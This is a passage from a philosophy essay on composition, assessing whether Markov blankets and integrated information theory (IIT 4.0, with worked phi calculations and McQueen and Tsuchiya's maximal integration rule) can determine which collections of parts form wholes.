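Mads Dengsø, Ian Robertson and Axel Constant suggest that the mistake is made before the analysis begins, by assuming that organism and environment are already separate. They would start with processes such as metabolism and treat organisms as relatively stable phases of them. This removes one questionable assumption, but the problem of choosing variables becomes one of choosing processes. To find where a farmer ends, someone still has to decide which of eating, digesting and ploughing to count.

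### Real blankets and the limits of the mind

In *Extended predictive minds*, Facchin grants for the sake of argument that blankets are real, objective boundaries of living systems, but argues that they still cannot be used to determine where the mind ends. He is addressing the debate over the extended mind, the view of Clark and David Chalmers that a person's thinking sometimes takes place partly outside her body, for example in a notebook she relies on to remember things. Some philosophers had hoped that blankets would settle this debate without the usual disputes about what makes a process mental.

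If a blanket marks the edge of an organism, assuming that it also marks the edge of the mind excludes the notebook from the start, and whether the notebook is part of the mind is the point in dispute. An independent argument that the mind stops at the edge of the organism would settle the debate without the blanket.

If blankets are nested, we need a criterion for choosing one, and that criterion will decide whether the mind extends into the environment. Several of Friston's followers say that the choice depends partly on what we want to explain. Facchin replies that our explanatory aims do not determine where someone's mind is located. For example, a neuroscientist who studies only the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, does not show that the mind is located only there.

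He also argues that using blankets to find systems is circular. A blanket is defined relative to some variable, so we need to choose the variable first. For example, Friston identified the eight most densely connected particles in his simulated soup and then computed the blanket around them.

The charge of circularity is too strong as it stands, since a computer could try every group of particles as the inside and rank the resulting blankets by some score, without anyone knowing the answer in advance. But then the score, rather than the blanket, determines which system is picked out. Facchin makes the same point about the criterion for nested blankets.

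Facchin also doubts that blankets are useful for tracking the mind's boundary, even if they do not define it. Depression is correlated with being divorced, losing one's job and being humiliated. A graph of the factors that affect someone's mental state might include all of these, and they could then form part of the blanket around that person's mind. Facchin finds it unintelligible that being divorced could be part of the surface where a mind meets the world. One could reply that only physical states should count as variables, which would exclude divorce but not the doctor's hammer.

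His last argument, which he also gives in his commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, concerns Hohwy's definition of internalism as the view that all mental processing happens inside the blanket. If a blanket surrounds everything that makes up the mind, internalism is true by definition. If Clark is right that the notebook is part of someone's mind, then the notebook is inside the blanket and Clark is an internalist. We can still ask whether the blanket goes around the notebook, but that is the same as asking whether the notebook is part of the mind.

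The same trick would make any theory of composition true, because we could draw a blanket around the parts of any whole and find them all inside. Blankets are informative about composition only if some collections cannot have one, or if there is some reason to prefer one collection over another.

### What each reading means for composition

On the instrumentalist reading, a blanket reflects a modeller's choice, so it cannot determine what exists. If things composed a whole exactly when a useful model put a blanket around them, a cardiologist's models would bring hearts into existence, and hearts would cease to exist if everyone lost interest in them. The modeller is also a problem for this rule, because if she is made of parts, something must have made them into a whole before she could choose any variables. Anna Ciaunica makes the related complaint that the whole debate leaves out the cartographer,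 who belongs to the territory as much as anything on the map.

Universalists and nihilists can be instrumentalists about blankets without weakening their views, because neither needs blankets to settle what exists. Only someone who wants blankets to restrict composition needs them to be more than useful devices.

On the realist reading, blankets can at least bear on what exists. But if every blanket in every accurate model is real, the rule excludes almost nothing, because almost any collection has a blanket under some choice of variables. A realist who wants fewer wholes has to say which choices of variables count, and the justification for that will be part of the theory of composition, probably the most important part.

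If the world is a network, as literalists hold, then its nodes are the correct variables. Literalists still cannot say which groups of nodes form a whole, because almost any group has a blanket.

### Whether some choices of variables are better

A position between these readings is more attractive. Modellers choose their variables, but some choices are objectively better than others, and a whole exists where there is a blanket under the best choice of variables. Anil Seth, Tomasz Korbak and Alexander Tschantz argued in the 2022 exchange that instrumental and realist interpretations lie on a continuum, which leaves room for this view. It also fits scientific practice, since scientists treat temperature and pressure as better variables for describing a gas than the average speed of every seventh molecule.

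To test the idea, take the three-variable Gaussian example again, in which *b* screens off the inside *i* from the outside *o*. Instead of those variables, a modeller could use these:

u = i + b + o

v = i − o

w = i − 2b + o

No information is lost, because we can recover the old variables from the new ones (for instance, i = u/3 + v/2 + w/6). Rewriting the probability density gives:

p(u, v, w) ∝ exp(−(u²/6 + v²/2 + w²/3))

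No term multiplies one variable by another, so *u*, *v* and *w* are independent. Both descriptions are exactly correct, but the first contains a thing, its boundary and its surroundings, while the second contains three unrelated quantities, which Friston and his colleagues would describe as separate systems.

We therefore cannot use accuracy to decide which variables are better. Simplicity, if anything, favours the wrong ones, since the first description needs five numbers (three diagonal entries and two connections) and the second needs only three. One could count the conversion formulas as part of the second description's complexity, but a modeller whose instruments measured *u*, *v* and *w* directly would not need them.

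The new variables are mixtures of the old ones, but *i* is equally a mixture of *u*, *v* and *w*, so we need a reason to start with the old set and call the new one artificial. Physicists often prefer variables like the new ones. For two identical pendulums joined by a weak spring, the sum and the difference of the two angles each follow a simple regular motion, while each pendulum speeds up and slows down in a complicated way.

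Intervention might provide the reason. Pearl's later work on causation treats a variable as something we could change without changing the system's other mechanisms. If we push on *i* alone, *u*, *v* and *w* all change, which suggests that *i* is the more basic variable. But a push that moves *i*, *b* and *o* by the same amount changes *u* and leaves *v* and *w* unchanged. Which variables can be moved separately depends on what is doing the pushing. Victor Btesh, Neil Bramley and David Lagnado make a similar point about agents in their commentary. One agent's intervention is, for another agent, just something that happens in the world, so they regard the line between inside and outside as a modelling choice.

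Location is a better reason to prefer *i*, *b* and *o* to *u*. If they are the states of three neighbouring places, then *u* is spread over all three. Physical influences travel from place to place, so variables that each belong to one place are arguably more basic, regardless of anyone's purposes. This also gives Colling some of what he asks for, because the vibrations that connect two clocks have to travel through the wall.

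But location does not tell us how finely to divide things. The hammer, the stretched muscle, the nerve and the ions at the last gate all have locations. The finest possible division returns us to the variables of fundamental physics, where nearly every region has a blanket. So to get boundaries around cells but not around arbitrary cubes of air, we need a reason to prefer some coarse variables.

The best argument for the middle position is that a good coarse variable helps us predict how a system will behave without knowing the finer details. Once we know the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, knowing where each molecule is adds almost nothing to our predictions. The average speed of every seventh molecule is useless by comparison. This is a fact about gases, so someone who preferred that variable would be making a mistake.

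Yet how well variables do this is a matter of degree. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane predicts what the cell will do next quite well, but the random opening of single ion channels sometimes matters. A theorist could say that a whole exists when the coarse variables are good enough, but "good enough" will have borderline cases. She could instead choose the variables that predict best, but in principle a more detailed description never predicts worse, so this takes us back to fundamental physics.

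The remaining option is to choose the variables that best balance accuracy and simplicity. Bayesian model selection has standard formulas for this that give exact answers. Under one of them, the Bayesian information criterion, a model should include an extra parameter only if it raises the log probability of the data by more than ½ ln n, where n is the number of observations. Suppose that linking the hammer to the spinal neurons takes one extra parameter and raises the log probability by 0.001 per observation. With 100 observations, the gain is 0.1 and the threshold is 2.3, so the model should leave out the link. With a million observations, the gain is 1,000 and the threshold is 6.9, so the model should include it.

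The patient's knee is the same after a million observations as after a hundred, but the blanket around the motor command now includes the hammer. The boundary depends on the amount of data, as it did when a leak counted as negligible if nobody could detect it. This is appropriate for a scientific model, since more data justify more detail. But it refutes the claim that the blanket determines whether there is a whole, because collecting more data can't bring an object into existence.

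## How integrated information theory picks out one system

The boundary in integrated information theory (IIT) is meant to be independent of any observer, unlike a blanket chosen by model selection. Tononi and his colleagues start from consciousness, which they take to exist whether or not anyone models it. They list features that they think every experience has, turn each feature into a requirement on physical systems, and turn the requirements into a calculation. The input is a full account of how some units affect one another, and the output is the sets of units that count as conscious systems. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the fourth version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*.

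### From experience to physical requirements

IIT begins with the claim that experience exists, which nobody can coherently doubt because doubting is itself an experience. Albantakis and colleagues add five axioms, properties they take every conceivable experience to have. Each axiom has a matching postulate, which sets a requirement on the substrate (the set of physical units that supports the experience). They treat physical existence as cause–effect power, so a thing exists physically if it can both affect other things and be affected by them.

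| | Claim about experience (axiom) | Requirement on the substrate (postulate) |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Experience exists. | Its units have cause–effect power. |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for itself. | It has this power over itself. |
| Information | It is this specific experience. | It has one specific cause and one specific effect. |
| Integration | It is a single whole. | Its power does not reduce to that of separate parts. |
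| Exclusion | It is definite. | Its power belongs to one definite set of units. |
| Composition | It has a structure. | Its subsets have causes and effects that overlap. |

Suppose you wake up and see your bed against a white wall. You see the left and right halves of the room as a single scene (integration), and you see the bed as standing in the room (composition). In IIT, "composition" means this inner structure of an experience, not the question of when parts make a whole.

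Albantakis and colleagues defend the axioms by asking us to imagine an exception. If we try to imagine an experience that isn't unified, we end up imagining two unified experiences. But we can imagine an experience without a sense of self or of space, and people report such experiences in dreams, in meditation and under drugs, so these features are not axioms.

The move from axioms to postulates is less secure. Albantakis and colleagues call it an inference to a good explanation, so someone could accept every axiom and still doubt that the unity of experience requires this particular kind of causal unity.

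### Why only one of the overlapping sets counts

Integrated information theory draws boundaries mainly through its exclusion postulate. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) presented an earlier version of the theory, which already included the claim that each experience has unique borders. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, give the example of the visual field, which includes the left and right sides but stops short of the back of your head. If we imagine seeing more or less than this, we imagine a different experience, which also has exact borders.

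The argument then runs as follows:

1. Every experience is definite, containing neither less nor more than it does.
2. So the set of units that supports an experience must also be definite.
3. In general, many overlapping sets of units have some integrated information, for instance a large part of a brain and the same part without one neuron.
4. When several candidates compete over the same units, "what exists is what exists the most". Albantakis and colleagues call this the principle of maximal existence.
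5. A set exists as one thing to the degree that its causal power does not reduce to that of its parts, and system integrated information (φs) measures this degree.
6. So the set with the highest φs supports the experience, and the sets that overlap it support none.

Albantakis and colleagues argue that if having the highest φs is the reason to count one set as a unitary entity, it is also the reason not to count competing sets. The set with the highest φs is called a complex. According to *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body*, IIT implies that the competing sets exist at best from the perspective of some other conscious entity.

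Steps 1 and 2 are not enough to establish the conclusion. They would still be true if the large part of the brain and the same part without one neuron each had its own experience, with its own exact borders. The principle in step 4 rules this out, but nobody can derive that principle by examining the visual field. Albantakis and colleagues again defend it as a good explanation.

### Two units that swap states

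McQueen and Tsuchiya introduce integrated information using the simplest system that has any. Units A and B can each be in state 0 or 1, and they swap states at every time step. If A is now 1 and B is 0, then A must have been 0 and B 1 one step ago, and the same will be true one step from now.

McQueen and Tsuchiya first use the simple measure from IIT 2.0. The pair has four possible joint states, and its present state leaves only one of them possible for the next step, so it carries log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 units of information about the future. By the same reasoning, it carries 2 about the past. A's present state alone carries none about A's own past or future, because A always takes its state from B, and the same is true of B. The integrated information is what the pair has beyond its parts:

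Φ(AB) = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2

Now add a second pair, C and D, which also swap states and have no connection to A and B. The four units have 16 possible joint states, and the present one again fixes the next, so together they carry log₂ 16 = 4 units of information. But each pair already carries 2 by itself:

Φ(ABCD) = 4 − (2 + 2) = 0

The group of four carries more information than either pair, but none of it is integrated, so the pairs are two separate systems. If we connected the pairs, the group could have some integrated information, but it would still not count as a system if either pair had more.

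IIT 3.0 gives the first pair a value of 1. A fixes the next state of B, which would otherwise be equally likely to be 0 or 1, so A has an effect of strength 0.5. A's present state also has a cause of strength 0.5, because it depends on B's previous state. B has a cause and an effect of the same strength. Cutting the connection from A to B removes A's effect and B's cause. A unit needs both a cause and an effect to count, so both units drop out. Each of the four lost causes and effects involves a shift in probability of 0.5, weighted by the unit's strength of 0.5, so the total loss is 4 × 0.25 = 1.

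### The causes and effects of a candidate set

*System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) introduced the measure that IIT 4.0 uses to find complexes. The measure is calculated from a table of transition probabilities, which gives the probability that setting the units to one joint state leads to each possible joint state one step later. The formalism assumes that time moves in steps, that the number of states is finite, and that the units' next states are independent of one another given the present state of all the units.

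The table covers what would happen under every possible intervention, so it doesn't depend on how often the system visits each state. Markov blankets, by contrast, depend on the probabilities of states in a steady state or over a history. More data can make a scientist's estimate of the table more accurate, but it doesn't change the table itself.

To score a candidate set, we treat all units outside it as background. We hold the background units in their present states when we calculate effects. When we calculate causes, we average over their possible previous states, giving more weight to those that fit the present state of all the units, including those in the set.

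The next step is to find the particular effect and cause of the set's present state. For a possible next state s̄, the intrinsic information is:

ii(s, s̄) = p(s̄ | s) × log₂[p(s̄ | s) / p(s̄)]

Here s is the set's present state, p(s̄ | s) is the probability that s leads to s̄, and p(s̄) is the average probability of s̄ over all starting states, weighted equally. The logarithm measures how much s raises the probability of s̄ above that average. The first factor measures how concentrated the set's power is on s̄ rather than spread over other states. The set's effect is the s̄ with the highest value. A similar formula gives the cause. Its first factor is the probability that s̄ came before s, and its logarithm measures how much s̄ raises the probability of s.

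For A and B, the next state is certain and its average probability is 1/4, so the intrinsic information is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2. If we add a unit that is randomly 0 or 1, each possible next state of the three units has a probability of at most 1/2 and an average probability of 1/8, so the intrinsic information falls to ½ × log₂ 4 = 1. Adding an irrelevant unit therefore lowers intrinsic information, and a larger set has more only if the added units constrain, and depend on, the rest.

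### The weakest division

A set might have a lot of intrinsic information only because it contains two separate systems, like ABCD. IIT 4.0 therefore compares the set with what remains after we divide it into parts. A division cuts the inputs, the outputs or both for each part, and cutting a connection means replacing it with random noise. The formulas are:

φe(θ) = p(s′ | s) × log₂[p(s′ | s) / pθ(s′ | s)]

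φs(θ) = the smaller of φe(θ) and φc(θ)

φs = φs(θ′), where θ′ is the division with the smallest φs(θ)/N(θ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the present state of the set, and s′ is the effect found in the previous step.
- θ is a division of the set into two or more parts.
- pθ is the probability of s′ after the cut.
- φe(θ) is the loss on the effect side, which counts as zero if the cut makes s′ more probable.
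- φc(θ) is the corresponding loss on the cause side.
- N(θ) is the number of possible connections that the division cuts, which is also the largest value φs(θ) could take.

The theory uses the smaller of the two losses because a system needs both causes and effects. It uses the weakest division because, as Albantakis and colleagues put it, "nothing exists more than the least it exists". Without N(θ), the weakest division would often be the one that splits off a single unit, because it cuts few connections. Dividing by N(θ) lets the search find a division between two large, weakly connected clusters. N(θ) is used only to choose the division, and the final score is the loss across it before dividing by N(θ).

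Cutting only the connection from B to A lowers the probability of the pair's next state from 1 to 1/2, a loss of 1 in units called ibits. Cutting both connections lowers it to 1/4, a loss of 2 ibits. Both cuts lose 1 ibit per connection, and IIT 4.0 breaks the tie by using the cut with the larger total loss. The pair's φs is therefore 2 ibits, while A and B alone each have a φs of zero.

The φs value of 2 depends heavily on the rule for ties. If A copied B wrongly once in a thousand steps, cutting the connection from B to A would be the weakest division, and φs would fall to just under 1. If B didn't affect A at all, cutting that connection would change nothing and φs would be zero. In general, φs is zero unless every unit in the set can influence every other, directly or through others in the set.

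Marshall and colleagues tested how wiring affects φs in sets of four noisy units, all switched off:

| Wiring | Weakest division | φs (ibits) | Share of intrinsic information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical ring | A, B from C, D (or A, D from B, C) | 0.34 | 48% |
| Three closely linked units, one loosely linked | A, B, C from D | 0.06 | 10% |
| Two closely linked pairs | A, B from C, D | 0.15 | 21% |

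In the last row, all four units affect one another, so the whole set has some integrated information. Applying the formulas to A and B, with C and D as background, gives about 0.24, and by symmetry C and D have the same value. Each pair has more integrated information than the whole set, so the four units form two systems even though signals pass between the pairs.

### Dividing a universe into systems

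We now have a score for every candidate set and can look for the highest. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* includes an example with three units, a, B and C, where the lower-case letter marks a unit that is off. The pair aB scores 0.17, while a alone scores 0.04 and all three together score 0.13. No set that shares a unit with aB scores higher, so aB is a complex. The units of the trio also work together, but the trio is not a complex because it overlaps with aB and scores lower.

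To divide a whole universe of units, we repeat the search. We find the set with the highest φs, count it as a complex, remove its units, and search again among the rest, so no unit belongs to two complexes. Overlapping sets that tie for the highest score exclude one another. The removed units still act as background for the remaining sets. The search ends when no units are left or no remaining set qualifies.

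*System Integrated Information* shows the search on a simulated universe of eight units. Five of them, A to E, form a ring of strong connections. F has a strong connection to itself, and G and H have strong connections to each other but respond very noisily. Weak connections link the ring, F and the pair. The search finds three complexes:

1. F alone, with a φs of 0.49.
2. The ring from A to E, with 0.12.
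3. G and H, with 0.06.

The mutual-dependence rule would count all eight units as one system, because each affects all the others. It could separate them only if someone set a minimum strength for a connection to count, as with the water boatman and the algae. IIT needs no such minimum, and counts the ring as a system because it scores higher than any other set that shares units with it, such as C, D and E, or the ring plus G.

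The highest-scoring complex is a single unit, F, which may be surprising. We can check its score by hand, because a single unit has only one connection to cut, the one to itself. With all eight units off, F has an 88% chance of staying off. If F had been on and the rest off, it would have had a 25% chance of being off at the next step, so the average is about 57%. The loss on the effect side is 0.88 × log₂(0.88/0.57), or about 0.56. On the cause side, the logarithm is the same but the first factor is the probability that F was previously off, about 78%, which gives 0.49. The score is the smaller of the two values, 0.49.

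Marshall and colleagues showed how a boundary appears in the ring by starting with A alone and adding B, C, D and E in turn. The intrinsic information rose with each addition, but φs stayed low through the fourth unit, because one could always cut the inputs to the newest unit without cutting a strong connection. Adding E closed the ring and φs jumped. Adding F, G or H then lowered it, because each is only weakly linked to the ring.

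Tononi and Boly expect the brain to divide in a similar way, into one large "main complex", which corresponds to a person's consciousness, and many tiny complexes outside it. They call these tiny complexes "ontological dust" and do not consider them conscious in any meaningful sense.

Once the search has found a complex, a second stage of the calculation describes its experience. This stage identifies the cause and effect of each subset of the complex's units and how these overlap. Φ is the total integrated information of these causes, effects and overlaps, and corresponds to the amount of consciousness. In IIT 2.0 and 3.0, Φ also determined which set was a complex, but φs does this in IIT 4.0.

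### Choosing the grain

So far we have taken the units as given. In a brain, they could be regions, neurons, molecules or something smaller, and a time step could last a minute or a microsecond. The states can also be coarse or fine. A neuron might have two states (silent or firing over a tenth of a second) or 256, one for each number of spikes from 0 to 255. The problem is similar to the one in the knee-jerk example, where changing the list of variables changed the blanket.

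In IIT, we try every grain and keep the one that gives the complex the highest φs. Albantakis and colleagues assume the search should begin with the smallest units that anyone can observe and manipulate. To build a larger unit, we take a group of small ones and a rule that converts their joint state into a single state. For example, we could count a group of neurons as "on" if at least half of them are firing. We then recalculate the transition probabilities for the larger units and search for complexes again.

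A group of small units counts as a single larger unit only if it has a higher φs than any system built from just some of its members. Otherwise it would reduce to its constituents. But unlike a complex, it doesn't need a higher φs than the larger systems that include it, so a neuron can be a unit of the complex in your brain without being a complex itself. If several groupings qualify, the correct one is whichever gives the whole complex the highest φs, regardless of the φs of the individual units.

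Integrated information theory replaces the modeller's choice of variables with a rule, which is an advantage over Markov blankets. However, the rule requires that smallest units exist and that we know their complete transition probabilities. Albantakis and colleagues admit that a practical model will meet neither requirement and will only capture what matters for a given explanation. When a scientist applies the theory to neurons, her choice of units therefore affects the answer, much as it does with Markov blankets.

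### The cost of an exact answer

The search is extremely expensive. Ten units already form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 candidate sets. A hundred units form about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

We must also find each set's weakest division. For all ten units together, there are nearly 49 million ways to split them into parts and choose whether to cut each part's inputs, outputs or both, though many of these cut the same connections. The search also covers coarser grains, where several units are treated as one. Two units with two states each have four joint states, and there are 7 ways to sort these into the two states of a larger unit. With three units, there are 127 ways. Longer time steps multiply the possibilities again.

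Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, puts the practical limit for exact calculation at roughly a dozen units, so researchers have to estimate when they apply IIT to anything larger. McQueen and Tsuchiya suggest looking for the scale at which feedback between units is most common, since sets without feedback have no integrated information. This is a reasonable guide, but it doesn't produce the exact boundary that makes the theory attractive. The definition may pick out only one set of neurons in a brain, but nobody can say which one.

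### A family of systems proved to be complexes

Calculation is feasible only for small systems, but a proof can cover systems of every size. In a preprint from October 2026, Mayeux claims the first proof that some systems satisfy every postulate of IIT 4.0, including exclusion. The systems are rings of units that are either on or off. At each step, a unit turns on if an odd number of units are on among itself and the next two clockwise. Mayeux proves that if the ring has at least eight units and the number of units is not a multiple of three, the whole ring is a complex in every state.

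The condition about multiples of three ensures that every state of the ring has exactly one predecessor, so the past is as definite as the future. The rest of the proof works because, under the odd-number rule, replacing one of a unit's inputs from its neighbours with noise makes the unit's next state equally likely to be on or off. Each unit affected by a cut therefore halves the probability of the right next state and adds exactly 1 to the loss, so the loss equals the number of affected units.

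In a ring of eight units, any division that affects just one unit cuts 7 possible connections, so it loses 1/7, or about 0.143, per connection. Divisions that affect two units lose at least 0.125 per connection, and those that affect three lose at least 0.114. But splitting the ring into arcs of two, three and three units can affect four units and cut 36 possible connections, a loss of only 0.111 per connection. The weakest division is the one with the smallest loss per connection, so it must affect at least four units, and the ring's φs is therefore at least 4.

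Removing a unit from the ring leaves a gap. In any set with a gap, cutting the inputs to a stretch of units that ends at the gap affects only one unit, so the set has a much weaker division than the full ring. Mayeux shows that a set of n units with a gap scores at most 4n/(n + 1), which is below 4. Seven units from the ring of eight score at most 3.5. The margin is narrow, but exclusion requires only that the whole ring score higher than any competing set.

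Mayeux's second result is that when all the units are on, Φ grows at least as fast as a power of two whose exponent is proportional to the square of the number of units. This lower bound is about 27 million for a ring of 20 units and 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ for a ring of 40, but it is negative, and so uninformative, for rings of eleven or fewer. Each unit in Mayeux's rings has only three inputs, so a large Φ does not require dense wiring.

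The preprint is too recent for other researchers to have examined it thoroughly, but its proofs are unusually easy to check. Mayeux wrote the definitions and theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a small program verifies every step of a proof. He chose the statements to prove, and AI language models wrote most of the formal proofs. Lean can confirm that the theorems follow from his definitions but not that his definitions match IIT 4.0. The two sets of definitions appear to differ in at least one way, since he gives every single unit a φs of zero, while Marshall and colleagues give F a φs of 0.49. This does not affect the main result, because a single two-state unit can never score above 1. In the printed theorem, the ring's φs is greater than 4, while the proof establishes only that it is at least 4, which is enough for the main result.

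The more important limits concern what the proof compares. The ring is the entire universe, so the proof compares it only with its own subsets, and no larger set could exclude it. Mayeux also keeps the units fixed. The exclusion postulate requires a maximum over grains as well, so the title's claim about "all the postulates" holds only if the ring's units are the correct ones. A physical device that followed the same rule would consist of smaller units, such as transistors or atoms, and the proof does not determine whether a grouping of those would score higher than the ring.

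## Maximal integration as a rule for composition

Tononi designed integrated information theory to find conscious systems, but its search also sorts the units of a universe into separate systems, which is roughly what a restriction on composition has to do. McQueen and Tsuchiya use it as one and remain neutral on whether the resulting wholes are conscious. Their rule is that some non-overlapping things compose an object if and only if they meet one of two conditions:

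- They form a complex, so they have more integrated information than any set that overlaps them.
- They have nonzero φ relative to a complex.

I will call these the complex clause and the part clause. McQueen and Tsuchiya work with IIT 3.0, so they use Φ to identify the complex. The small φ in the part clause is a score for a group of units inside a complex. It is above zero if the group has a cause and an effect within the complex that do not reduce to the separate causes and effects of the group's members.

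### Parts inside a complex

Complexes never overlap, so a complex cannot have a smaller complex as a part. McQueen and Tsuchiya point out that, with the complex clause alone, the most integrated region of a brain would contain no neurons, molecules or atoms, only whatever is smallest. The part clause is meant to restore these things as parts. In the pair of units that swap states, each unit has a φ of 0.5, so each exists as a part of the pair. The pair has a φ of zero when we treat it as a part of itself, because A's influence on B and B's influence on A are two separate influences, so the pair exists only because it is a complex.

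Inside a complex, the part clause can give sensible results. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood* that, in a grid where each unit affects its neighbours, a connected patch has its own place in the cause–effect structure but a scattered group does not. A row of five units therefore has 15 parts out of 31 possible groups.

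However, the part clause does not restore everything that McQueen and Tsuchiya want. It applies to groups of the complex's units, and those units may be large. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) consider the possibility that the units in our brains are minicolumns, clusters of 100 to 1,000 neurons. In that case, the conscious region would have minicolumns and some groups of minicolumns as parts, but still no neurons, molecules or atoms.

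Tononi and colleagues would reject the part clause. They hold that if a conscious person exists, the neurons that support her experience do not also exist, either as parts or as small systems of their own. Tononi and Boly say that in a conversation, one person speaks to another and no neurons speak to neurons. So the rule is McQueen and Tsuchiya's adaptation of integrated information theory, and its defenders cannot assume that the theory's own arguments support both clauses.

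### From life and consciousness to feedback

McQueen and Tsuchiya present the rule as an improvement on two earlier restrictions. Van Inwagen argued that only self-maintaining things are composite, and that only living things maintain themselves. Merricks argued that only things with causal powers beyond those of their parts are composite, and that only conscious beings have such powers. McQueen and Tsuchiya think both were on the right track but relied on imprecise ideas. Biologists have repeatedly failed to define self-maintenance, and Merricks's claim about conscious beings rests on an argument for a strong form of mind–body dualism that many philosophers reject.

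They look for feedback instead of self-maintenance. Feedback is a loop of influences that returns to where it started. Without such a loop, a system's state depends entirely on what reaches it from outside, so the system makes no difference to itself. Feedback is a clearer idea than self-maintenance, but a much weaker requirement. Two units that swap states forever have feedback, but they don't repair or sustain anything, as a cell does when it rebuilds its own membrane.

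Merricks requires a whole to have causal powers beyond those of its parts acting together. The maximal integration rule puts integrated information in place of those powers. But integrated information measures what the whole would lose if we cut the connections between its parts, and a cut stops the parts from acting together, so this is not the comparison Merricks requires. Tononi and colleagues say that anyone who can predict the next state of A and the next state of B can predict the next state of the pair. They reply that prediction differs from causation, and that a pair can have a cause that neither unit has alone. But a nihilist can accept every score the theory assigns and take it to show only how strongly the units affect one another.

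### A cut-off between 0.99 and 1.01

Sider's argument against restricted composition needs the premise that no continuous series contains an abrupt cut-off. The complex clause implies that some do. Suppose A and B form one pair, C and D form another, and we strengthen the links between the pairs in tiny steps. For simplicity, assume each pair's Φ stays at 1.00. If all four units together have a Φ of 0.99, there are two systems, but if they have a Φ of 1.01, there is only one. The pairs then survive only if they have nonzero φ as parts of the larger system.

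The values are invented, but a similar step occurs in any series in which a larger set overtakes its rivals. If the scores tied at exactly 1.00, none of the three sets would score higher than every set that overlaps it, so none would be a complex. That result is strange but exact, and the rule gives exact results wherever its values are defined. So far, they are defined only for networks of separate units that change in steps. McQueen and Tsuchiya accept this limit and cite an extension to quantum networks as a sign that researchers can widen it.

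Markosian's brute cut-offs are exact too, but nothing explains where they fall. In integrated information theory, the principle of maximal existence is meant to explain where borders fall. Tononi and colleagues say it gives a sufficient reason why a thing has its particular border and not another. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, likewise call the border "non-arbitrary" because maximal irreducibility defines it.

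The principle does explain why the cut-off falls at 1.00, since that is the score the larger set has to beat. If only the most integrated of several overlapping candidates can exist, then a margin of 0.01 is no more mysterious than a one-vote margin in an election.

The maximal integration rule needs a reason why only one of several overlapping systems can exist. Tononi and colleagues argue that overlapping systems can't share units because this would multiply the units' causal power "for free", and they compare this ban to the conservation laws of physics. A universalist would answer that a whole's power is simply the power of its parts, so recognising the whole adds no power.

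McQueen and Tsuchiya cannot use the ban on sharing units, because the part clause lets a minicolumn and a brain region exist even though they share units. Their rule allows a group inside a complex to exist alongside it, but not a group that contains a complex. A ban on sharing units would rule out both.

A better defence applies Merricks's point about new features to consciousness. If every complex has its own experience, then one subject replaces two when the four units pass 1.00, and a new subject is plausibly a difference in kind. McQueen and Tsuchiya give up this defence by staying neutral about consciousness. In their version, the four units interact almost exactly the same way at 1.01 as at 0.99, and only the whole itself is new. Sider could reasonably find that as hard to believe as an object whose existence depends on the position of one particle.

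The cut-off would stay sharp even if existence came in degrees, a view that McQueen and Tsuchiya mention but do not adopt and that most philosophers reject. The larger set would exist to degree zero while it scored 0.99, because competing sets would exclude it, and would jump to degree 1.01 once its score passed theirs.

### Verdicts on ordinary things

McQueen and Tsuchiya calculated integrated information only for toy systems, namely the pair that swaps states and two such pairs with no connection between them. Their conclusions about ordinary things are estimates based on whether feedback is most common among molecules, cells, organisms or groups.

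| Candidate | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Water molecule | Probably exists | Its atoms may affect one another in loops, giving it a little Φ when isolated or a little φ within a larger complex. |
| Lake | Unknown | Either no group of water molecules scores higher than a single molecule, or the lake scores higher than any of its parts. |
| Class of students | The students exist, but the class does not | Students respond to one another, but far less than the parts of one brain do. |
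| Forest | Unknown | Much of the feedback is inside each tree, but trees also share water, nutrients and warnings of insect attacks through underground fungi. |
| Flock of starlings | The birds exist, but the flock does not | Each bird follows about seven neighbours, while a neuron in a typical mammalian brain has feedback with 1,000 to 10,000 others. |
| Internet | Could become an object | It could in principle become more integrated than a brain, but its users may not want a network they can't control. |
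| Table | Probably does not exist | It has little feedback at any scale, and its most integrated parts may be single molecules. |

The fish in the lake exist whether or not the lake does. They do not exclude it, because the lake consists of water and has no fish as parts. If the internet did overtake the brain, McQueen and Tsuchiya expect that brains would still exist, because they would have nonzero φ relative to the internet. But on the usual reading of integrated information theory, brains would no longer be conscious.

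The amount of feedback is only a rough guide to integrated information, which also depends on how the links are arranged. In the simulated universe of eight units, a single unit linked to itself scored higher than a ring of five. The cerebellum has many more neurons than the cortex, but Tononi and colleagues expect it to contain only tiny complexes because it consists of separate modules with few loops. Barrett and colleagues add that several measures used in place of Φ often move in different directions when the same setting changes. Comparing seven neighbours with thousands therefore does not establish the verdict about starlings, though it may well be right.

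The classroom verdict has a more serious problem. McQueen and Tsuchiya say that the students' brains, "and therefore, the students", exclude the class. But a student's brain is also inside a body, so it excludes the body for the same reason it excludes the class. Tononi and colleagues accept this. They expect the maximum to be in a region towards the back of the cortex, and the rest of the body to consist of a vast number of tiny complexes. The part clause doesn't solve this, because a body is not part of the region of cortex inside it.

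If Tononi is right about where the maximum is, the rule implies that there are no human bodies. Van Inwagen and Merricks both accept that human organisms exist, so a rule that refines their views should too. One could say that a person is the region of cortex, but that is a large claim about persons, and nobody adopts it just to explain why a class is not an object.

McQueen and Tsuchiya defend their verdict on tables in three ways. They doubt that our everyday familiarity with tables matters much in metaphysics, they adopt van Inwagen's way of paraphrasing ordinary talk about tables, and they appeal to the ancient Eleatic principle that to exist is to have causal powers.

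The appeal to the Eleatic principle is the weakest of these, because tables seem to have causal powers, such as holding up a plate. McQueen and Tsuchiya exclude tables by adding that a composite must have powers over itself, a condition the original principle lacks. Tononi and Boly can justify the condition by saying that experience exists for itself, so its physical basis must act on itself. Someone who is neutral about consciousness needs another reason for it.

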